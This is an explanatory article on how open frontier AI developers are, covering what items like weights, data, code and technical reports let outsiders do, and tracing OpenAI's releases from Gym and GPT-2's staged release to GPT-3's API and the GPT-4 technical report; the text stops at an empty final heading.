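# How open are frontier AI developers? From published code and papers to technical reports

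## What can an AI developer publish, and what does each item let others do?

Openness in artificial intelligence means how much of a model, and of the work that produced it, a developer releases for others to use. It matters most for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, because almost nobody else can afford to. People argue most about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, because it once released its language models for download and now sells access to the strongest of them.

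The word "open" is used loosely. A developer can publish many things, from a scientific paper to the finished model, and they are useful for different purposes. The differences follow from how developers build a language model.

### How developers build a large language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. To build one, developers collect enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and split the rest into tokens. They also choose an architecture, which is the design of the network that will process those tokens. Nearly all of them use some version of the transformer, a stack of layers with an "attention" mechanism that determines which parts of the input matter most for predicting the next token. The network contains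 billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Pretraining sets those weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet follow instructions well.

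Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Developers then build the model into a product with a chat window, web search and filters that block some requests. ChatGPT is such a product, and GPT-5 is one of the models OpenAI has used in it.

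*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The team pretrained a model with 32 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text, then trained it more briefly on material rich in mathematics and code and on long documents. Post-training used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That sum mostly covers running a recipe the team had already worked out on smaller models. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that a leading commercial system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

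### What each item is good for

Each stage of building a model produces something the developer could publish: the text, the code, the settings or the weights. Developers can also publish documents about the model. A technical report generally describes how a model was built and how well it performs, but it may leave out how the model was built, as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did. Outsiders usually don't review these reports. A system card, issued when the model is released, covers the risks the developer tested for, the model's limits and its safeguards. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets others use the model on the developer's servers.

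| Item | What outsiders can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Learn a method, criticise it, try it on other models | Rebuilding a particular model, unless the paper gives every setting and the data are available |
| Training code | Inspect the procedure, rerun it, adapt it | The same model, without the same data and enough computing power |
| Training data | Search for private, copyrighted or test material; retrain on it | Running the finished model |
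| Description of the data | Judge what kinds of sources went in | Checking the description; retraining on the same text |
| Weights | Run the model privately, modify it, study its internals | Finding out reliably what it was trained on; rebuilding it from scratch |
| Evaluation results | Compare models on the same tests | Confirming the scores, without the test code, the prompts and access to the model |
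| Technical report | Learn what the developer chose to disclose | Filling the gaps |
| System card | Learn which risks the developer tested and what it found | Repeating tests on versions the developer never released |
| API access | Use the model, build products on it, test its behaviour | Inspecting the model, keeping a copy, or stopping the developer from changing it |

Weights have the most immediate practical use of anything a developer can publish. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending private data to the developer, fine-tune it for a minority language or legal drafting, or remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back or make people install a corrected version.

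The weights don't show how or on what data a model was trained. They are a long list of numbers, and nobody can simply read the training text off them. *Instella* (2025), a report on a small model released with its data recipes and code, explains that outsiders who have only the weights cannot reproduce a model and struggle to audit it for contamination, meaning test questions in the training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers it has already seen.

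Undisclosed training data can make research results hard to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues describe experiments that applied reinforcement learning to open-weight models whose training data was undisclosed. Meaningless rewards sometimes raised test scores as much as correct ones did. One explanation is that the earlier training data included the test material, so almost any further training helped the models recall it. Without the data, outsiders can't easily tell whether that happened or the experiments revealed something new about learning. The Olmo team therefore published a version of its model for such experiments, along with its data, after removing overlaps between the reinforcement-learning problems and the earlier training text.

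Access to the training data also lets researchers trace Olmo 3's written reasoning back to the text it learned from, according to Ettinger and colleagues. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists every training dataset, with its version and licence, for two models from Swiss public institutions. The team says it honoured website owners' requests to keep automated collectors away, even for text gathered before the request. Website owners can check this claim against the data, which they could not do with only a description of it.

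Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Checkpoints let others study how a model changed during training, which the final weights alone don't show. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how post-training changed six base models. It could follow the changes stage by stage for two generations of Olmo and for Apertus, because their developers had published a checkpoint after each stage, but it could compare Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 only before and after post-training.

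Checkpoints and code together also let outsiders run controlled experiments by changing one thing partway through training, which they can't do with only the final weights. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained an altered version of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, and compared it with the institute's own checkpoint from the same training step. It then post-trained both with the institute's published scripts.

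Publishing a recipe without the weights is less common. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) comes with public instructions and test outputs for 48 training runs of one type of model, but no weights. Anyone who wants those models has to train them again. That is a nuisance for small research models, but for a frontier model it would put replication, meaning rebuilding the model or repeating a result from what the developer has published, beyond nearly everyone. Even the $2.75 million for Olmo 3 is far more than most university groups could spend on one experiment. The Allen Institute seems to have had this in mind, because it also published a sample of its pretraining data, about a fortieth of the full size, for people with fewer chips.

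Evaluation results let others rank models by their scores, but the scores are often hard to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclosed about their main models. Twelve published results of capability tests, but only two, IBM and AI21 Labs, published the code and prompts that would let others repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much of the ranking came from memorised answers.

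API access lets outsiders run their own tests, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. But outsiders are testing whatever the company is serving that day, often with filters around it, so a result from March may not hold in June if the company has changed the model. Wan and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 companies disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder to know which model one has tested. Competitors can also use an API to train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, which copies some of the stronger model's abilities but not its weights.

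### Openness is not transparency

People often use "openness" and "transparency" interchangeably. Openness concerns what a developer releases for others to use. Transparency is how much a developer discloses about a model, including how it was made and what effects it has, whether or not the developer releases it.

A company that puts its weights online but says nothing about its training data is fairly open but not very transparent. Anyone can run the model, alter it and test it for dangerous abilities, but nobody outside can say whether the company trained it on private medical records. If a company instead keeps its weights on its own servers and publishes 200 pages on the risks it tested for, it is fairly transparent but not very open. Readers learn a good deal about how the company thinks and what it found, but they cannot download the model and repeat the work.

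The index by Wan and colleagues gives a percentage score for disclosure on each topic. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 75% for basic information about the model, while Claude 4, which Anthropic offers only through its own and its partners' services, scored 25%. Claude 4 scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on risks (60% against 20%) and on the measures taken to reduce those risks (80% against 20%). Neither company disclosed much about its training data.

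Among the 13 companies, those with open-weight models scored higher on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM, which releases its weights, came first by a wide margin. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), it was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also release weights, but all three scored in the bottom half. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and did not release its main model's weights, came second.

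Public weights and detailed reports are also poor substitutes for each other. If weights are public, outsiders can make up for a missing risk report, at least partly, by running their own tests, but they have no comparable way to make up for missing information about the training data. If a model is closed, the developer's report may be nearly all the evidence about how it was built, so how far readers can trust the report depends heavily on who checked it.

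### Who checks the documents

Documents that describe AI models go through very different checks, even though they tend to look alike, with an abstract, charts and a list of references. Before a journal or conference accepts a peer-reviewed paper, independent specialists read it and can demand changes or recommend rejection. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review, so any serious scrutiny comes later, from readers who choose to check it. A company that publishes a technical report or system card has a commercial interest in the product it describes, and it decides which tests to include and which details to leave out. The report may still be accurate, but nobody outside the company had the power to make it answer questions.

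*Nature* published a paper on DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at the AI company Hugging Face, called the publication "a very welcome precedent" and argued that without such sharing it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks.

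The review revealed DeepSeek's training approach, but how the model works through reasoning problems remained unclear, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher questions the review process and the DeepSeek paper's claims of innovation and low cost, and calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits.

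Peer review is not designed to guarantee that outsiders can repeat the work. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, asks authors whether they provide their code and data. Under its guidelines, reproduced in *LangFlow* (2026), authors may answer "no", and reviewers should not reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. Training a large language model costs so much that reviewers could hardly rerun it, so they judge the paper by its text.

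A report without peer review can in some respects be easier to check than a reviewed paper, provided the developer has released enough alongside it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* records a small example, found by the team that retrained OLMo 2. The Allen Institute's public logs show that its program added up the errors across tokens in one stage of post-training, while the version of the code the team was using averages them by default. Someone who ran that code unchanged would have followed a different procedure from the institute's without knowing it. The team used averaging for both of the models it compared.

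## How did OpenAI go from releasing models to selling access between 2015 and 2022?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, backed by Elon Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others, and said it intended to share its work. Its first widely used releases were tools for other researchers. They addressed the problem that papers leave out small details that can change a result. The team retraining OLMo 2 later had much the same problem with the averaging code.

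### Shared tools and a small language model

In April 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a collection of test tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game or controls a simulated robot and collects rewards when it does well. OpenAI's announcement said that researchers were publishing results on tasks that differed in subtle ways, such as the exact rule for giving rewards, and that these differences could make a task far easier or harder. Gym gave everyone the same Atari games, small Go board and simulated robots. OpenAI promised to change a task's version number whenever it changed the task, so that scores under one number would stay comparable. Some of the robot tasks required a licence for MuJoCo, a physics program that was proprietary at the time.

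OpenAI followed with Baselines in May 2017. It contained working code for reinforcement learning algorithms that others had published, starting with DQN, which DeepMind had used to learn Atari games from the screen image. OpenAI (2017) had examined ten popular reimplementations of such algorithms and found subtle bugs in six, some of which made the reported scores too high. OpenAI's own team also made mistakes. When its program converted the colour screen of the game Seaquest to grey, a wrong setting for green removed the fish from the image the algorithm learned from.

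DeepMind's paper also contained an ambiguous sentence about "clipping" errors. Someone working only from the paper could easily choose the more natural reading, which stops the program from learning from its largest mistakes, and conclude that the algorithm was weak. With the code, they could look up what to do, or download one of OpenAI's trained game players instead of training their own.

A researcher who blogs as danieltakeshi (2018) called Baselines OpenAI's "most important product", ahead of its Dota 2 player and its dexterous robot hand. The researcher also described the code as notoriously hard to use and extend, and reported that its DQN part still seemed wrong after a major rewrite. The researcher could find this apparent fault and report it publicly because OpenAI had published the code.

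In June 2018 OpenAI released the first GPT, a language model that is tiny by current standards. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues named the training data (BooksCorpus, over 7,000 unpublished books) and gave the number of layers, learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Pretraining took a month on eight graphics processors. OpenAI released the weights so that others could skip this step and only do the fine-tuning, which for most tasks needed just three passes through a much smaller dataset.

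The code was less complete than the paper. SourceForge's *finetune-transformer-lm* describes it as a minimal program for fine-tuning, built around one test in which the model picks the right ending for a short story. Anyone who wanted to repeat the pretraining had to write the code for it from the paper's description. Scores on the story test varied slightly between runs, and the median over several runs was slightly below the single run in the paper. Outsiders still used the release quickly. Ecosyste.ms' *PyTorch implementation of OpenAI's Finetuned Transformer Language Model* lists a version that the company Hugging Face wrote for a different programming framework, with a script to load OpenAI's weights.

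OpenAI also published its calculation of the training compute, the total number of operations used in training. It multiplied eight processors by 30 days, by 12 trillion operations per second, and by 0.33, because the processors did useful work about a third of the time. The result was 0.96 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

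### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them in posts with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval, which suggested that someone had found them worth reading. The results surprised people because OpenAI had not trained the model for particular tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems on a reading comprehension test without using the test's 127,000 training examples. It could also continue a prompt for a page or more in passable prose. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

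OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to release the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text from it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It cited its 2018 Charter, which had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and said it was "not sure" that the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other groups could rebuild the model, but wanted to keep the number of groups with access small for a while and give people time to discuss what such systems might do.

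Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers the day after the announcement as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and didn't deserve the press coverage. Others said OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract publicity. These complaints were compatible, since withholding an ordinary model would make it look extraordinary. Withholding the weights also broke with researchers' normal practice of sharing trained models, and it kept them from testing OpenAI's claims about how good or dangerous GPT-2 was.

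OpenAI released the model in four steps over nine months. It later revised its count of the weights, so two sets of sizes are in circulation.

| Date in 2019 | Size first given | Revised size | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | The paper and text-generation code |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models and part of the training data; access to the two larger models for selected partners |
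| August | 762 million | 774 million | A report on the release and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | A program for detecting GPT-2's text and a model card, a short document on the model's limits and biases |

In February, OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its original stance. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) later wrote that it had "opted to experiment with a 'staged release'", which makes the plan sound more settled than it was.

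OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the pauses allowed time to reassess risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, four institutions worked on these questions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning.

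The Cornell results gave some grounds for worry. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist probably would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model. A later Cornell survey gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of ten, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to release the full model in November. That reasoning is fair but limited. It compares the full model only with one OpenAI had already released in August, so the increase would have looked small even if the August release had been a mistake.

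Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and used it to generate propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could do the same, but left open whether any would.

Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI judged too low to rely on. In August it had estimated that a working system might need 99.9% or better. Because most text online comes from people, even a small error rate can make most flags false. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and catches 95% of the machine-written posts but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds, it would wrongly flag only about ten human posts. OpenAI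 also found that text from larger models was harder to detect and expected the problem to get worse.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had built or used a tool for either. It admitted that it could not know about every threat. Outsiders had used the smaller versions to make ordinary things, including a program that completed lines of code and a website where anyone could type a prompt.

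Withholding GPT-2 mattered less as the year went on. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated the model. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own full-size version, and by November other organisations had released larger language models. OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give the field a full example of the process.

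*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release of GPT-2 started a debate, but that some still recommended the tactic. One weakness was that OpenAI chose the partners who would examine its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that nobody would appear to risk losing access by publishing unflattering results.

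Seven years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He credited it with leading OpenAI to "the strategy of iterative deployment", which means gradually giving people access to increasingly capable systems and learning from what happens. Altman is probably right about the harm, given how little anyone found and how soon equivalent models were available. The research from 2019 held up better, since readers did find the text convincing and detectors did make too many mistakes.

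GPT-2's staged release is less closely linked to iterative deployment than Altman suggests. It ended with OpenAI publishing the full model online. With its strongest models since then, OpenAI has used iterative deployment to give more people access over time without having to release the weights. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* presents the post as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions, and links the GPT-2 example to a principle under which the company reserves the right to change course.

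### GPT-3: a detailed paper without the model

By the time GPT-3 appeared, OpenAI's incentives had changed. It had set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, and Microsoft had become its most important investor. In the post announcing Microsoft's investment, which TechTalks quotes, OpenAI wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its computing costs but "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner, but within a year it was offering a product.

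OpenAI still published its research in detail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its main novelty was that users could give it a new task by typing a few examples into the prompt, with no further training. When given examples, it correctly predicted the last word of 86.4% of passages in one test, compared with the previous record of 68%.

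The paper gives the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for GPT-3 and for seven smaller models trained alongside it. It also says that the design was GPT-2's with a change to the attention mechanism, so people who had studied the earlier release knew most of the architecture already. For the data, Brown and colleagues published this breakdown:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
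|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages), filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

OpenAI deliberately used the sources it considered better more often. Readers can check the columns against each other. Training covered 300 billion tokens, and 60% of that is 180 billion, which matches the stated 0.44 passes over the filtered web text. For WebText2, 22% of 300 billion is 66 billion, or about 3.5 passes, but the stated figure is 2.9, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. The discrepancy hardly matters, but nobody could have noticed it if OpenAI had written only that it used "a mixture of web pages and books".

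The GPT-3 paper describes Books1 and Books2 only as two collections of books from the internet, so outsiders couldn't tell which books they contained or assemble the same ones. The paper does disclose that the team tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some of them in. Retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues measured the effect of the overlap and marked or left out the scores that it might have inflated.

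### Working out the training compute

The paper contains enough to estimate how much computing went into GPT-3. Training a transformer takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much computing again, which adds four. For GPT-3 that gives:

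6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

Training GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days (each is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), some 3,800 times as much compute as the first GPT needed two years before. At six operations per weight per training token, Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 10^24 operations. By 2025, a non-profit laboratory had used over three times GPT-3's training compute on a model it gave away.

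The rule of six is an approximation. Brown and colleagues state that one of the smaller models, with 2.7 billion weights, took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days to train. The rule gives 56, which is close enough for comparing models that differ a thousandfold.

The estimate requires only the number of weights and the number of tokens, and OpenAI published both. Without them, an outsider would have had to work from the hardware, as OpenAI had done for the first GPT. That would have been difficult, because the paper names the type of chip and identifies Microsoft as the provider of the cluster, but doesn't give the number of chips or the number of days. The estimate still relies on OpenAI's figures being accurate. Outsiders could check the arithmetic, but they couldn't download the model and count the weights.

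### Why OpenAI sold access

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened an API to GPT-3. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) identified the API as the company's first commercial product. Access began as a private trial for approved applicants, and OpenAI reviewed how open-ended and risky each app built on the API was before the public could use it.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The largest models were so expensive and difficult to run that few organisations besides big companies could have used the weights. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse by cutting off customers, whereas it could not withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

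The argument about size holds for the full GPT-3 but not for the smaller models in the paper, which OpenAI also kept private. The smallest had 125 million weights, about as many as the GPT-2 version that anyone could download in February 2019, and several others would have run on ordinary research hardware.

An API gave OpenAI control over misuse that a download would not, and OpenAI had a better case for that control than in 2019. Brown and colleagues found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones. But only seven months earlier, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being abused, so the API was a precaution against a stronger model, not a response to known harm. Revenue and control were both reasons to choose an API, and outsiders can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

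Anyone could examine GPT-2 without permission, but researchers who wanted to study GPT-3 had to apply to an academic access programme. The programme started with "a very limited number" of researchers and had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020. OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation, and it kept upgrading the models while researchers were testing them.

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 and use the model's technical innovations in its own products. OpenAI (2020) announced the same deal that day without the word "exclusive", and stressed that API customers would notice no change. The two accounts are compatible, because other companies could still pay for GPT-3's output while Microsoft alone had a licence to the underlying technology. Neither post sets out the terms. Microsoft, which had also built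 the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained the model, described the deal as a way to "democratize" AI. In this sense, "democratize" means letting many people use a system, whether or not any of them can inspect it.

### A mixed record in 2021 and 2022

OpenAI continued to release models after GPT-3. In January 2021 it published CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, and put weights for some versions online. In September 2022 it released Whisper, which turns speech into text, with weights in several sizes. It did not release the training data for either model. In 2024, OpenAI cited CLIP, Whisper and Triton, a free programming language for graphics processors, as evidence that it still supported open releases.

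OpenAI released no open language models between GPT-2 and the summer of 2025, but it did openly release CLIP and Whisper. Fortune (2025) overlooked these two when it wrote that OpenAI had not released an "open" model in that period.

OpenAI kept control of the systems that generated pictures and code. It announced DALL-E, which generates images from text descriptions, on the same day as CLIP. It later published a paper and the component that compresses images into tokens, but not the much larger network that produced an image from the text. In 2022, OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service, at first to a limited group. A competitor, Stability AI, soon offered its own image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI also began with hosted access and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

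OpenAI followed a similar pattern in 2021 with Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that wrote computer code. It described Codex in a paper and released the 164 programming problems it had used as a test, but kept the weights private. Other developers then adopted the problems to measure their own models. Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft subsidiary's coding assistant, and OpenAI offered the model to other customers through the API.

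In early 2022, OpenAI published the method behind InstructGPT but did not release the model. The paper explained how OpenAI combined example answers from contractors with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learned to predict the contractors' preferences and supplied the rewards. It reported that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Many other developers applied the method to their own models, but they could examine OpenAI's version only by paying to use it.

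The models OpenAI released labelled or transcribed existing material, while the ones it withheld produced new text, images or code, which people could misuse more easily. The withheld models also had the most obvious commercial value, so a company concerned only with revenue would have made much the same choices. Whisper slightly complicates this pattern, because OpenAI began selling it through the API in 2023 even though anyone could already download it.

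OpenAI published no research paper about ChatGPT when it launched the model on 30 November 2022. In a blog post, it said it had trained ChatGPT using InstructGPT's methods, with slight differences in data collection, and had based it on a model in the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI did not give the number of weights or tokens, so nobody could repeat the calculation that the GPT-3 paper had made possible.

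## What did the GPT-4 technical report disclose and withhold in 2023?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. It had finished training the model in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and had spent the following months testing it and training it further to refuse dangerous requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) appeared on the same day. It is 98 pages long, including appendices and a system card. OpenAI is the only listed author, but several pages of credits name the staff who worked on each part, including those who monitored the training run. The report does not include the length of that run.

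### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture (including the number of weights), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Its list of omissions ended with "or similar", which could cover almost anything else.

The GPT-4 technical report describes the model's design and training in two sentences' worth of detail, which would fit many language models of the time. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4, a "Transformer-style" model, to predict the next token, using public data and data licensed from other companies, and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

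Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI disclosed that most of the pretraining text dates from before September 2021. It also said that it removed some erotic text with automatic classifiers and word lists, and mixed in practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks.

The system card also describes part of the post-training in detail. OpenAI gave a copy of GPT-4 a written rubric and had it sort the answers of the model being trained into categories, such as a polite refusal, an evasive refusal, harmful content or a safe answer, which then affected the reward. Another developer could try this technique from the description, so the report's claim that it gives no details of the training method is slightly too sweeping. The main omission is pretraining, which produced most of the model's abilities.

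### Exam scores that outsiders could only partly check

The report gives far more detail about what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI tested it on dozens of exams written for people. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it got 86.4% right, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported poor results. GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles on LeetCode and ranked below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests.

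The appendices explain how OpenAI prompted the model, graded its answers, and checked whether test questions appeared in the training data. For each question, a program picked three random 50-character stretches and searched for them in the pretraining text. If any turned up, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. OpenAI then recalculated each exam score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores. OpenAI acknowledged that this check could miss reworded questions. Nobody outside the company could run a better one because they didn't have the training text.

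GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics, after training on some of the test's practice problems. OpenAI disclosed this and advised readers not to treat the score as that of a model new to the test. But it described the amount of this training only as "a tiny fraction" of the training budget, so readers can't judge how much the practice helped.

OpenAI also used different versions of the model for different exams. It ran the multiple-choice questions on a version from 1 March 2023, the essays on one from 23 February and a biology olympiad on one from December 2022. It released Evals, its software for running such tests, which helped outsiders test the version on sale.

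### Predicting GPT-4 from much smaller models

A developer can afford a training run of this size only once, so it can't try out many settings at full scale. OpenAI therefore tried to predict the results from cheap runs. Its first target was the final loss, which is the average penalty for wrong guesses about the next token once training is over. It measured this on its own internal computer code, which it had kept out of the training data, and assumed that loss follows this formula:

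L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the lowest loss that training can approach, and it remains because text is never fully predictable. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and measured their losses. It then fitted a, b and c to these losses and used the formula to calculate the loss at GPT-4's compute.

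As an invented example, suppose three small models use a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the big model's compute, and their losses are 2.56, 2.25 and 2.00. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.31, and the second lowered it by 0.25, about 80% as much. If the pattern holds, the next four tenfold increases will lower it by 0.20, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10, so the big model's predicted loss is about 1.41, compared with a floor of 1.00.

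OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run, and reported that the actual loss closely matched the prediction.

Loss is hard to interpret, so OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write code. It used HumanEval, the programming problems it had published with Codex. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that pass its tests, and the formula was:

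−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The constants α and k are positive, so as compute grows, the left side falls towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%. Because the formula averages logarithms, a rise in the pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 25% to 50%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

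OpenAI acknowledged that the method has limits. On one reasoning test, Hindsight Neglect, models had become worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do poorly.

Outsiders can follow this reasoning but can't check it. The graphs set GPT-4's compute at 1 and show the smaller runs as fractions of it. The same curve would fit whether GPT-4 took 10^24 operations or 10^26, since changing the unit of compute only changes the constant a. OpenAI did not release the code it tested the models on or publish the fitted constants, and readers can't verify its account of when it made the predictions. Brown and colleagues had shown a similar trend for GPT-3, but they gave the size of each of the eight models and the number of tokens it was trained on.

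### Calibration and the system card

OpenAI published at least one finding that reflected badly on its own methods. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI's graphs for a subset of MMLU show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after post-training. Its scores on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed, from 73.7% before human feedback to 74.0% after. The loss of calibration matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the model. Finding the cause would require access to both versions of the model and to the post-training data.

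The system card covers risks from false statements to weapons. More than 50 outside experts tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, and the card shows answers from an early version beside those from the launch version. Testers researching unconventional weapons found that GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours compared with search engines, though they couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI cautioned that it had hand-picked the examples and that its testers were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

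The card includes predictions that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private. OpenAI had hired forecasters to estimate whether launching GPT-4 would push competitors into a careless race. They expected that delaying the launch by another six months or launching more quietly would reduce that risk.

### How the three documents compare

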